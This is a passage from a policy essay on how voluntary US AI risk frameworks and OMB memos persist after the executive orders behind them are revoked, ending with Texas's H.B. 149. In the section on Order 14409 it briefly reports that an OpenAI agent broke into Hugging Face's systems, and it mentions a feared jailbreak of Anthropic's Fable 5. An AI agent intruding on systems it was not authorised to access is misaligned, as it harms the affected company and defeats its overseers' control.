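# Soft law residue: how voluntary AI risk frameworks outlast the policies that created them

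## Voluntary AI frameworks and the policies that produced them

Soft law residue is the part of a voluntary framework, technical standard or government memo that stays in use after the policy behind it has ended. American AI governance produces a lot of it because the policies tend to be short-lived. The United States has no comprehensive federal statute on AI, and presidents have set AI policy largely by executive order, which a new president can easily revoke. Documents written under or alongside those orders may outlast them. By the time an order is revoked, a state legislature may have cited such a document in a statute, or a developer may have built a testing team around it.

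### Soft law and hard law

Soft law means rules or commitments that set expectations but are not legally enforceable on their own. In Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*, Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant of Arizona State University similarly define it as a programme that creates "substantial expectations that are not directly enforceable by the government". Hard law means statutes, regulations and contracts whose breach carries a legal penalty or remedy. Contracts count as hard law because a court will hold a company to what it signed, whoever first wrote the words. A sentence saying that a developer shall document its safety tests is soft law in a government handbook, but it becomes hard law once a customer copies it unchanged into a purchase agreement.

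Residue can therefore gain more force than the original had. Much of the writing on soft law treats voluntary rules as a first step towards legislation. Pasqua, in *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance*, traces the European Union's AI Act back to ethics guidelines that an EU expert group drew up in 2019. Liu (2026), in *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, argues that voluntary frameworks should be the first stage of a deliberate pipeline towards statutes. Both accounts mostly assume a government that still wants its voluntary text to succeed. With residue, the sponsor has lost interest or turned hostile, and the text persists because somebody else has come to depend on it.

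Speed is the usual reason for choosing a voluntary instrument. Before a US agency can adopt a binding regulation, it must generally publish a proposal, let the public comment, and publish the final rule at least 30 days before it takes effect. Guidance faces fewer procedural requirements, as the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Use of Guidance Documents* explains. According to *Agency Control and Internally Binding Norms*, an article in the Yale Law Journal, agencies can issue guidance faster and in far greater volume than rules, but with far less accountability, and they may not use it to establish a "binding norm".

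Speed does not explain every case, though. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards laboratory, spent 18 months on its AI framework. It used the time to gather expertise from outside government, receiving about 400 sets of formal comments from more than 240 organisations, according to Dark Reading's *NIST Risk Management Framework Aims to Improve Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence*. Liu adds a political benefit, which is that companies that help write the rules have less reason to fight them.

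A voluntary framework needs no votes in Congress, where bills to create binding rules can stall. Senator Ed Markey introduced an AI Civil Rights Act in 2024 and again in December 2025, but Liu reports that it had not reached a floor vote by September 2026. The Obama administration published a voluntary Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights in 2012 and drafted a bill in 2015 to make it enforceable. Industry and consumer advocates both attacked the draft, and no member of Congress would sponsor it. Voluntary frameworks also suit an administration that opposes binding rules on principle.

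Enforcement is the obvious weakness of voluntary frameworks. Gutierrez and Marchant's project collected 634 AI soft law programmes published between 2001 and 2019, and only about 30% publicly mentioned any mechanism for enforcement or implementation. That count predates every AI instrument described below, so it is weak evidence of current practice, but the problem remains. Pasqua observes that firms may ignore voluntary guidelines when commercial and political pressures are strong.

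### Four kinds of instrument

The main American voluntary framework is the AI Risk Management Framework, or AI RMF, which NIST released on 26 January 2023. Congress had called for it in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, so the framework owes its existence to a statute, and it came out nine months before President Biden's AI order of October 2023. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) sorts the work of managing AI risk into four functions:

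- Govern covers policies, roles, training and accountability across the whole organisation, and it runs through the other functions.
- Map is the groundwork on a particular system: its purpose, the people it may affect, its likely failures, and an initial decision on whether to go ahead at all.
- Measure covers testing, before deployment and regularly afterwards, with documented test sets and metrics.
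- Manage is where the organisation ranks the risks it has found, decides whether to mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept each one, and keeps the means to switch a misbehaving system off.

The functions divide into 19 categories and 72 subcategories, most of them phrased as outcomes. Some are less demanding than they look. One subcategory under the measure function calls for organisations to demonstrate that the system is safe and that its remaining risk does not exceed their risk tolerance. But NIST does not prescribe a tolerance, and each organisation determines and documents its own under the map function, so a hospital with a low tolerance and a start-up with a high one could both satisfy the subcategory. NIST also states that the actions are not a checklist and that users may select among the categories. It left evaluating the framework's effectiveness to its own future activities.

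ISO/IEC 42001 is a technical standard, a more rigid kind of document. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published it in December 2023. It covers AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines through which an organisation runs its AI work (ISO/IEC, 2023). Any organisation that provides or uses AI products can apply it. Under the standard, management must adopt an AI policy and assign roles, and staff must assess and treat AI risks and assess the impact of AI systems. The organisation must then audit itself, report the results to management, and correct anything that does not conform. An annex lists reference controls. The standard has the same clause structure as ISO's standards for quality and security management, which makes it easier to add an AI management system to an existing one.

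Because ISO/IEC 42001 consists of requirements, an outside auditor can check an organisation against it and issue a certificate. ISO (2025) has since published a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, for auditing bodies. The certificate covers the management system, so it is evidence that the organisation has procedures for assessing its models, but not that a given model is safe.

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issues memoranda that instruct federal agencies. Its memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), sets the rules for agencies' own use of AI. Agencies must appoint a Chief AI Officer and apply minimum risk practices to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that could have significant effects when deployed. They must stop using a high-impact system if they cannot properly mitigate its risks.

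Companies write the remaining kind of instrument themselves. A frontier safety framework is a document in which a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, publishes how it will test for and limit severe risks from its models. Each statute on the subject sets its own threshold for who counts as a frontier developer. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, issued an early example, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy ties the company's safeguards to the dangerous capabilities its models reach. On its own, such a document binds the company roughly as much as the company chooses. Pasqua, whose examples of corporate self-regulation include Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard and IBM's ethics board, argues that such instruments often lack enforcement mechanisms and that companies may put reputation ahead of substantive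 compliance.

### What orders and memos can bind

An executive order is a written directive from the president. Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, a primer for Congress, explains that an order has the force of law only if it rests on a power the president holds under Article II of the Constitution or by delegation from Congress. Most orders direct government officials. Some use government purchasing to influence private companies, but courts can block them. In 1996, a federal appeals court struck down an order that barred the government from contracting with employers who permanently replaced lawful strikers.

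An OMB memorandum has a narrower reach. M-25-21 applies to executive agencies, including the independent regulators, but excludes AI that is part of national security systems. A footnote states that the memo "does not create rights or obligations for the public", so it gives citizens no right to sue if they think an agency has skipped a required risk assessment, and it imposes no duties on developers. Metzger and Stack's *Internal Administrative Law* (2017), however, treats such directives as a body of law in their own right, binding on officials and the main means by which presidents control the executive branch.

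The same document can be hard law for an agency and soft law for a company. Liu describes orders and memos as having "no legal authority", which seems wrong as a general statement, since a valid order does have the force of law. But the description is about right for an OMB memo's effect on a private developer. Liu is also right that orders and memos are easy to cancel.

An executive order stays in effect after the president who issued it leaves office, until a court strikes it down, Congress overrides it or a president revokes it with a new order. In an example from Richards, President George H. W. Bush issued an order in 1992 requiring most federal contractors to post a notice that workers need not join a union. President Clinton revoked that order in 1993, President George W. Bush revoked Clinton's order in 2001, and President Obama revoked the 2001 order in 2009. Congress rarely intervenes.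 One study that Richards cites found that it had modified fewer than 4% of executive orders.

Revoking an executive order does not automatically undo what agencies did under it. When President Obama revoked two of his predecessor's orders on rulemaking in 2009, he also instructed agencies to rescind the rules, guidelines and policies that had implemented them. President Trump's revocation of the 2023 AI order did not address the agency actions taken under it, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*.

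The Biden-era memo on agency use of AI, M-24-10, was one of the documents that remained in effect after the original order was revoked. A new order then directed the budget office to revise the memo, according to Akin Gump's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI* (2025). On 3 April 2025, 73 days after the revocation, M-25-21 rescinded and replaced M-24-10. M-25-21 cites a 2020 statute, the AI in Government Act, as having required a memo of this kind, so a later administration can probably rewrite the guidance more easily than it can do without any.

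The federal orders that matter most here are these:

- 30 October 2023: President Biden signs Order 14110, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, which President Trump revokes on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records.
- 23 January 2025: President Trump signs Order 14179, on removing barriers to American leadership in AI.
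- 11 December 2025: President Trump signs Order 14365, which seeks to limit the states' authority to regulate AI.
- 2 June 2026: President Trump signs Order 14409, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which sets up a voluntary pre-release review of frontier models.

### A four-step test

People who say that a framework "survived" a change of policy can mean quite different things. Four questions help to separate them.

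1. Does the text survive? Somebody must still publish the document or keep it in use. Survival comes in degrees: NIST is now revising the AI RMF, and the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 tasked it with removing references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, as NIST itself notes.
2. Does a law or contract cite it? A citation gives the text a footing that does not depend on its original sponsor.
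3. Can anyone enforce it? This needs a regulator, a court or a contracting party with power to act, and the answer may differ between a federal agency and a private company.
4. Does it change what a developer does? The change has to be one that would not have happened otherwise. A company that would have run the same safety test anyway is under no constraint, however many statutes mention the test.

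NIST published its Cybersecurity Framework, an older relative of the AI RMF, in 2014 under a 2013 executive order, and the framework has outlasted three changes of president. Liu reports that Ohio, Iowa, Connecticut and Utah are among the states that have written it into safe-harbour statutes. These statutes give a company an affirmative defence against lawsuits over data breaches if its security programme follows a recognised framework.

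The text survives and laws cite it, but the framework is still voluntary for private operators of critical infrastructure. Ohio's safe-harbour law does not require companies to adopt it, though a company that ignores it gives up a possible defence. The framework stopped being voluntary for federal agencies in 2017, when an executive order and an OMB memo gave them 90 days to report on how they were implementing it, with their technology budgets at stake.

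The last step does not strictly depend on the one before it. Liu also reports that private firms began to adopt the framework as their default because federal audits and budgets centered on it. If that is right, a voluntary framework changed how companies behaved when nobody could compel them, though Liu gives no figures on how many would have done much the same without it.

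## What survived the revocation of the 2023 executive order

The White House's 2023 executive order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Order 14110), mostly required agencies to write guidance, appoint officials and collect information. They had finished much of that work by January 2025. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office through Order 14148, which rescinded a list of Biden-era actions, according to the Congressional Research Service.

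Three days after the revocation, Trump issued Executive Order 14179, which told officials to review everything agencies had done under the old order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. The parts that survived had to pass this review, at least formally, and those with their own legal basis generally fared best.

### NIST's documents and the reporting duty

The revocation didn't threaten the AI RMF, since the framework predates the order and has its legal basis in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. The Act added a section to the law governing NIST (15 U.S.C. 278h-1, listed in the legal database CounselStack) and directs NIST to update the framework periodically. A president can influence what NIST writes, as the current revision shows, but can't repeal that section by order, so NIST must still maintain a framework.

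Order 14110 then directed NIST to produce companions to the framework. In July 2024 NIST published a Generative AI Profile, which lists 12 risks that generative models create or worsen and suggests more than 200 actions, organized by the functions of the AI RMF. It also extended its guidance on secure software development to generative AI. Once finished, neither document depended on the order. NIST has its own statutory authority to publish guidance, and the revocation removed no private-sector duties because companies had never been required to follow these documents. NIST left both available.

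Unfinished work was more vulnerable because it still needed staff and a sponsor to be completed. NIST's guidelines on how developers should manage the risk of people misusing their models were only in their second draft when Trump revoked the order.

The duty to report large training runs was the closest thing in the order to hard law for developers. Biden based it on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the government demand information from industry. Companies had to tell the Commerce Department if they were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. They also had to share their safety test results and describe how they protected the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned.

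In September 2024 Commerce proposed a rule that would have made these reports quarterly, but it had not finalized the rule when Trump took office. The Defense Production Act remained in force, but the order had directed Commerce to use it to require the reports, so the duty lapsed with the order and no regulation had to be repealed. A final rule would have been harder to remove, because Commerce would generally have had to seek public comment again. California later used the order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in its own frontier AI law.

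### From AI Safety Institute to CAISI

Executive Order 14110 did not mention an AI Safety Institute. The Commerce Department set one up inside NIST in late 2023 to do testing that the order had assigned, and no statute required it. Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm, describes the institute's model testing as an attempt to mirror the safety institutes of the United Kingdom and the European Union. All this made the institute look like an easy target for a new administration.

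In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) instead of closing it. He presented the change as a break with regulation and censorship, but CAISI stayed in NIST and kept its voluntary agreements with developers and its evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical weapons risks. It also took on the assessment of foreign models and became industry's main contact in government for AI testing.

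### The rules for agencies' own AI

The Office of Management and Budget issued M-24-10, its memo on agency use of AI, in March 2024, as Order 14110 required. It later replaced that memo with M-25-21 and, on the same day, replaced M-24-18, the companion memo on buying AI, with M-25-22. M-24-10 and M-25-21 are much more similar than the politics around them would suggest.

| | M-24-10 (March 2024) | M-25-21 (April 2025) |
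|---|---|---|
| Chief AI officers | Every agency names one within 60 days; at least Grade 15 on the federal pay scale in smaller agencies | Every agency keeps or names one within 60 days; at least Grade 14 in smaller agencies |
| Use-case inventories | Annual, with a public version | Annual, with a public version |
| Classes of risky AI | Two: "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" | One: "high-impact" |
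| Minimum risk practices | Testing, impact assessment, independent evaluation, monitoring, staff training, human oversight and public notice. Rights-impacting AI also needs discrimination checks, notice to people harmed, appeals and opt-outs | Testing, impact assessment with independent review, monitoring, staff training, human oversight, appeals and public feedback |
| Deadline for the practices | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |
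| Waivers | The chief AI officer may waive a practice if following it would raise overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations; report to the budget office within 30 days | Same test, same 30-day report |

Merging the two classes also changed what they cover. Under M-25-21, AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, access to housing or credit, health and safety, or critical infrastructure. M-24-10 had also counted harm to the climate and environment as a safety matter, but M-25-21 dropped that category.

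Agencies must now offer human review and appeals, "when appropriate", for any high-impact system, whereas these protections had applied only to rights-impacting AI. People no longer have a general option to opt out of an AI-enabled decision, although the Office of Management and Budget asks agencies to offer one in pilot programmes when possible. Small, time-limited pilots are otherwise exempt from the minimum practices if the chief AI officer approves them. Discrimination remains as one item in the impact assessment.

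Agencies were supposed to have the old practices in place seven weeks before Trump took office, but M-25-21 gave them another year to document the new ones.

Statutes explain part of this continuity. The Advancing American AI Act of 2022 requires the inventories, and the AI in Government Act requires agencies to publish compliance plans every two years until 2036. Chief AI officers have no such statutory protection, and the memo bases their post on two executive orders, 14179 and 13960. Trump issued Order 13960 in December 2020, and it had already set principles for federal AI and required agencies to list their uses of it. So some of what looks like Biden policy surviving under Trump began in Trump's first term, and Biden's officials built on it.

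### Testing models before release

In August 2024 the AI Safety Institute signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* called them the first of their kind. The agreements would give the institute access to major new models before and after public release and provide for joint research on measuring and reducing risks. SoS-VO's *US AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, a summary on a security research site, linked the work to Executive Order 14110 and to leading developers' voluntary commitments to the White House.

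The testing agreements with two AI developers outlasted the order. CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. On 5 May 2026 it announced further agreements, which brought the number of developers to five (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*).

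Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* adds that developers may hand over versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. This matters because evaluators learn little about whether a model can carry out a dangerous request if it refuses.

The arrangement was still optional. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not cover every frontier developer. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the White House was still urging Meta to join.

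### The terms of Order 14409

Trump signed Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, less than two weeks after declining to sign a very similar draft because of concerns about stifling innovation. The draft gave the government up to 90 days of early access to a model, which the signed order cut to 30. Some industry officials had wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR Group. BGR Group also found that the signed version added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials the lead agencies must consult.

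Section 3 contains the terms for developers. The government first develops classified benchmarks for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then determines which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies.

If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and may work with the government to choose those partners. Trusted partners could include companies that run critical infrastructure, so the public launch may come even later.

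The order also rules out any reading of section 3 that would authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It is therefore soft law for developers, who break no rule if they decline to take part.

Some lawyers were unsure that the review would feel voluntary. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine asks whether the government might use the review period to impose "soft mandates" or extract concessions. Wilson Sonsini (2026), another firm, points out that the order never defines "advanced cyber capabilities" and apparently leaves the definition to the classified process. This would make it hard for a developer to predict whether its next model was covered, and for outsiders to check.

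### What the government has done since

The government intervened without waiting for the voluntary framework. Anthropic released its Fable 5 model about a week after Trump signed the order. Officials soon became alarmed about a possible jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards), and the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Anthropic had about 90 minutes' notice and no workable way to sort users by nationality, so it shut down both models for everyone, according to Quartz (2026).

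*GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* recounts that two weeks later the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to roughly 100 companies and federal agencies, and that Fable 5 returned within days.

In late June two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI complied and released the model first to about 20 organisations.

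OpenAI called the limit on GPT-5.6's public rollout a "short-term step" while it helped the administration develop the framework, according to teiss' *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT-5.6*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers". Axios reported that the administration lifted the restrictions in early July.

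The framework was ready by the order's deadline of 1 August, according to a White House official quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials went through it with selected companies on 4 August and decided not to publish it. Outsiders know about it mainly from people who attended the meetings or were briefed on them. By their account in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a covered frontier model is a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".

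It also excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, although the order does not require this. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) argues that the exclusion will be hard to defend if open models approach the cyber abilities of closed ones. That seems right, since a capability threshold should not depend on how the developer distributes the model.

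During the 30-day review, companies would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit employees' access and log everyone who used it. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for launch rather than early versions. This makes the test more realistic but leaves less time to fix whatever the evaluators find.

Axios reported that the companies at the August meeting could not photograph or scan the document, and that by September some were working from memory. One source summed up its definition of a covered model as "you know what I mean". The final copy also lacked a process for publicly reporting incidents that models cause before their release, a gap that became obvious after an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Smaller developers complained that companies not at the meeting could not see the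 rules. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, Nolan (2026) relays critics' worry that Washington may be deciding who gets a head start.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, announced in September, would have been an obvious candidate for review. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at the "critical" cyber level of its own safety framework, and the company delayed the release for more testing, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). But as long as the review framework stays secret, outsiders can't readily tell whether Astra counted as a covered model or whether the government used its 30 days.

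The White House had still not released the document by 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed which models it covers as an unresolved issue. Its full title calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. The events of June support that description better than the order does. Anthropic had to comply with a directive, and OpenAI, having seen this, complied with a request made two weeks later.

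### Inherited institutions or a new need

One explanation for this continuity is that the Biden administration left behind a testing office, signed agreements and working rules for federal agencies, which its successor found easier to adapt than to replace. The other is that AI models became good at finding and exploiting software flaws, which would have given any administration a reason to examine them before release. Either could have led to government testing in 2026, so the fact that testing continued does not show which is right, but the dates offer better evidence.

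M-25-21 appeared in April 2025 and CAISI got its new name that June, about a year before Order 14409. The memo covers subjects such as benefit decisions and medical devices, so fear of AI-enabled hacking is unlikely to explain it. Inheritance, with help from the statutes, better explains what survived in 2025.

Soft law residue does not explain Order 14409 well. For more than 16 months after revoking Biden's order, Trump issued no order on reviewing models before release. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine calls Order 14409 a marked departure from a "largely hands-off approach" and links it to the recent release of models that had found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities. Anthropic had initially limited access to one of them, Claude Mythos, to a small group of companies.

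The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) likewise presents the order as a cybersecurity measure. An administration's own explanation is weak evidence of its motives, but this one is consistent with what officials did in June, when they restricted Anthropic's models over a security concern before they had any framework to apply.

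The choice of agencies also suggests that the government was not simply continuing an old programme. CAISI would have been the natural body to run the reviews in that case, but the order puts the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in charge, and gives the Commerce Department a consulting role through NIST. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* cites reports that officials wanted traditional national security agencies to handle the work.

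CAISI lost some of its public role when officials told it to pause public reports on its model reviews while they implemented the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays reporting by The Wall Street Journal. The order's benchmarks cover only cyber capabilities, a narrower scope than CAISI's testing, which also covers biological and chemical risks.

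Still, CAISI remained involved. Quartz noted that it reportedly had GPT-5.6 under review in late June. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the new framework was expected to mirror evaluations already under way. The May 2026 agreements fit either explanation, because they extended an existing programme when concern about cyber-capable models was already high.

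By June 2026 the government had a stronger reason than in 2023 to want early notice of powerful models, and it could still have invoked the Defense Production Act to require it. Instead of reviving the lapsed reporting duty, Order 14409 asked for voluntary access, which several developers had already agreed to give CAISI. This suggests that the new need prompted the government to act and that the inherited agreements helped determine how it did so. However, an administration opposed to binding rules might have chosen a voluntary scheme even without a precedent.

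The division of labour in the unpublished framework would be better evidence. If CAISI's staff run the evaluations with tests they developed under the earlier agreements, much of the new system is inherited. If the NSA does the testing itself with benchmarks it built, the government has mostly started again and kept little beyond the idea of asking developers for early access.

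## How statutes refer to voluntary standards

Five months after President Trump revoked the 2023 order, Texas enacted a law that refers to NIST's Generative AI Profile, which was produced under that order. Governor Greg Abbott signed the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, on 22 June 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the act, following the profile can help a company defeat a lawsuit by the state.

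No president can undo that with an executive order, but Congress could override the act. In the signing statement filed with the Texas Legislature's bill, Abbott said that if federal law bars states from enforcing AI rules, he will instruct agencies to protect the state's federal funding.

Texas used incorporation by reference, in which a law or contract gives an outside document legal effect by naming it instead of copying its text. Legislators attach a consequence to the document, such as a duty or a defence. Companies then have to obtain the document (NIST's publications are free, while ISO sells its standards) and work out how it applies to them. If a dispute reaches court, the judge reads the document together with the statute to decide whether the company did enough to meet the duty or qualify for the defence.

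That decision is easier with a building code, which might specify the width of a fire exit, than with the AI RMF, which is flexible by design. Attaching a statutory penalty or defence to such a text doesn't make it more precise.

### Static and dynamic references

A static reference fixes one edition of the outside document, and a dynamic reference follows whatever edition is current. Texas enacted one of each in 2025. *S.B. No. 1964*, which covers public-sector use of AI, requires a state department to write a code of ethics with guidance that "aligns with" the "AI RMF 1.0". The defence in H.B. 149 depends on the "most recent version" of the Generative AI Profile.

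Static references go out of date. NIST is now revising the AI RMF, but the Texas code will have to align with version 1.0 until the legislature amends the law, and the legislature doesn't meet again until 2027. This may not matter much, because S.B. 1964 sets only a minimum and the department can add newer guidance. But if NIST deletes or contradicts something in version 1.0, Texas agencies would have to keep following advice that NIST had abandoned.

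With a dynamic reference, legislators approve future versions of a standard before anyone has written them. The Generative AI Profile covers harmful bias, information integrity and environmental impacts, so it is an obvious candidate for the kind of edits that the White House has already ordered to the AI RMF. If NIST makes such edits, the conditions of the Texas defence will change on the day it publishes them, without a vote by the Texas legislature.

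A stricter edition would also take effect immediately, and a company that complied the day before might no longer comply. Legislatures can soften this with a grace period after each revision, but H.B. 149 doesn't include one.

Some state courts have also objected to dynamic references on constitutional grounds, because a legislature that adopts future text in advance gives part of its lawmaking power to an outside body. The objection is probably weaker when the reference is part of a defence rather than a duty, because nobody has to use a defence.

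NIST could also withdraw the profile. The "most recent version" would then presumably be the last one it published, though H.B. 149 doesn't settle this. The act also accepts "another nationally or internationally recognized" framework for managing AI risk, which is a more useful fallback. ISO/IEC 42001 would probably qualify, so the defence could remain available without NIST's involvement. But the act doesn't put anyone in charge of deciding which frameworks count as recognised, and a company relying on a less familiar one wouldn't know whether it qualified until a court ruled.

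### Five legal effects

The same framework can carry very different legal weight depending on the words around the reference. From strongest to weakest, the main options are:

1. A duty to conform makes the document mandatory in practice. Under S.B. 1964, the state's code of ethics must align with the AI RMF, and the Texas Legislature's official analysis of the bill confirms that state agencies and local governments must adopt the code. The department released a draft with seven principles in November 2025, according to Educate Texas' *November 2025 AI Policy Cheat Sheet* (2025). Colorado's original AI Act, since replaced, put a similar duty on private businesses that use AI.
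2. A presumption of compliance means that a company following the document has obeyed the statute unless somebody proves otherwise. Fryc, in *Incentives or Obligations?*, an analysis for the Future of Privacy Forum, gives the example of Washington's HB 2157. The bill would presume that companies following the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001 conform with its requirements.
3. An affirmative defence leaves the company to prove that it followed the document. H.B. 149 provides that a defendant "may not be found liable if" it meets certain conditions, one of which involves NIST's profile.
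4. A duty to consider requires a company to take the document into account. The Montana Legislature's *SB 212* (2025) calls for a risk management policy that "considers guidance and standards" in the AI RMF. A company could presumably consider the guidance, reject most of it for good reasons, and comply.
5. A duty to disclose requires only a public account of what the company does. California's SB 53, as Fryc describes it, makes frontier developers disclose how far they incorporate "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". New York's RAISE Act is similar.

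This ranking covers only what the statutory wording requires. A duty to disclose may affect a company more than a duty to consider if a regulator can fine the company for a false disclosure but nobody can fine it for failing to consider.

### The Cybersecurity Framework as a precedent

State legislatures had already used NIST's older Cybersecurity Framework in this way. Congress confirmed NIST's responsibility for that framework in the Cybersecurity Enhancement Act of 2014 and kept it voluntary. Liu traces how it then gained force in stages, beginning with federal audits.

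Federal agencies already had chief information officers responsible for security and inspectors general who audited their security programmes every year. In 2016 the White House budget office and the Department of Homeland Security rearranged the auditors' metrics to match the framework's five functions. This took no new statute or executive order, and agencies didn't need extra money or staff. The change gave agencies that wanted a good audit a reason to organise their security around the framework, a year before anyone required them to.

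The requirement came in 2017, with Executive Order 13800 and a budget office memo. The order made agency heads personally responsible for managing cyber risk, and the budget office could flag or cut the technology requests of agencies that did badly.

According to Liu, procurement rules then extended the framework's standards to government contractors, and Ohio and other states later wrote the framework into their safe-harbour laws on data breaches.

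In 2016 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, published guidance comparing the framework with the failings of companies in its past cases. According to The National Law Review's *New Executive AI Order Mandates Minimally Burdensome Approach by States* (2025), the commission suggested that some of those companies might have avoided liability if they had followed such standards. Companies therefore had some reason to see the framework as a measure of adequate security even where no statute mentioned it.

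The Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights was in a similar position in 2012. It listed seven rights over personal data, and President Obama promised to work with Congress to make them law. A draft bill in 2015 would have let the Federal Trade Commission enforce them. Industry called the bill a threat to innovation, while consumer groups said it was full of loopholes and would override stronger state laws.

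Liu attributes the different outcomes to leverage. The government could impose the Cybersecurity Framework on its own agencies through audits and budgets, and on contractors through purchasing. It had no such leverage over consumer internet companies because it was not Facebook's customer and did not fund Google's technology budget. Only legislation could have made the privacy rights binding, and it failed.

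This is plausible, but two cases can't establish it, and they differ in other ways. The privacy bill would have imposed enforceable rules on companies across the economy, so it drew more opposition than guidance that most firms could ignore. Leverage also doesn't fully explain the state breach laws. Any state legislature could have built a similar defence around the seven privacy rights without federal help. It probably mattered that the Cybersecurity Framework was a maintained technical document with many existing users, so that a company could organise a programme around it and a court could examine the result.

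NIST's AI documents had much less of this history when state laws began citing them. Colorado, Montana and Texas enacted laws citing NIST's AI guidance within two and a half years of the AI RMF's release. A court deciding whether a company complied with the Generative AI Profile will have few years of audits and established practice to consult.

### A Texas investigation, step by step

The Texas act, H.B. 149, replaced a much stricter bill that Representative Giovanni Capriglione filed in December 2024, according to *Texas AI Law at 6 Months* (Driscoll, 2026). The earlier bill was modelled on Colorado's law and the EU's AI Act, and included impact assessments and mandatory bias testing. Industry resisted it, the Trump administration opposed that style of regulation, and Capriglione filed H.B. 149 in March 2025.

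The act mostly prohibits harmful purposes. A company may not develop or deploy AI in a way that "intentionally aims" to encourage self-harm, violence against others or crime. It also may not develop or deploy AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and unequal outcomes alone don't prove that intent. The act doesn't require private companies to adopt any NIST document, and refers to NIST only as part of a defence.

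A Texas resident who complains that a company's chatbot encouraged self-harm can't sue under the act, because only the attorney general can enforce these provisions. But a complaint through the attorney general's website allows the office to issue a civil investigative demand, a formal order to hand over information. The demand can cover the system's purpose, training data, inputs and outputs, performance metrics, known limitations, and monitoring after release.

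If the attorney general concludes that the developer broke the law, the office must notify the developer in writing and wait 60 days before suing. Even a developer that followed no framework can avoid the lawsuit by fixing the violation within that time, documenting the fix and changing its policies to prevent a repeat.

If the developer doesn't fix the problem, the attorney general can seek an injunction and penalties. The penalties are $10,000 to $12,000 for a curable violation, $80,000 to $200,000 for an incurable one, and up to $40,000 a day for a continuing one. The state would have to show that the developer intentionally aimed to encourage self-harm, and a dangerous answer from the chatbot wouldn't prove that on its own. The developer might then invoke the AI RMF.

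Fryc and Driscoll both describe the Texas defence as resting on the AI RMF, but the act names the Generative AI Profile, the framework's companion for generative models. A developer that had followed only the main framework would need to rely on the clause about other recognised frameworks, which should be easy because few AI risk frameworks are better known.

Law firms have summarised the rest of the defence in different ways. Jackson Walker's *Texas 89th Legislature* presents substantial compliance with NIST's profile as sufficient to escape liability. Norton Rose Fulbright's *The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* describes a safe harbour for companies that discover potential violations through their own efforts, which is closer to the text. Under the act, the defendant must have discovered the violation, and it must have done so in one of four ways:

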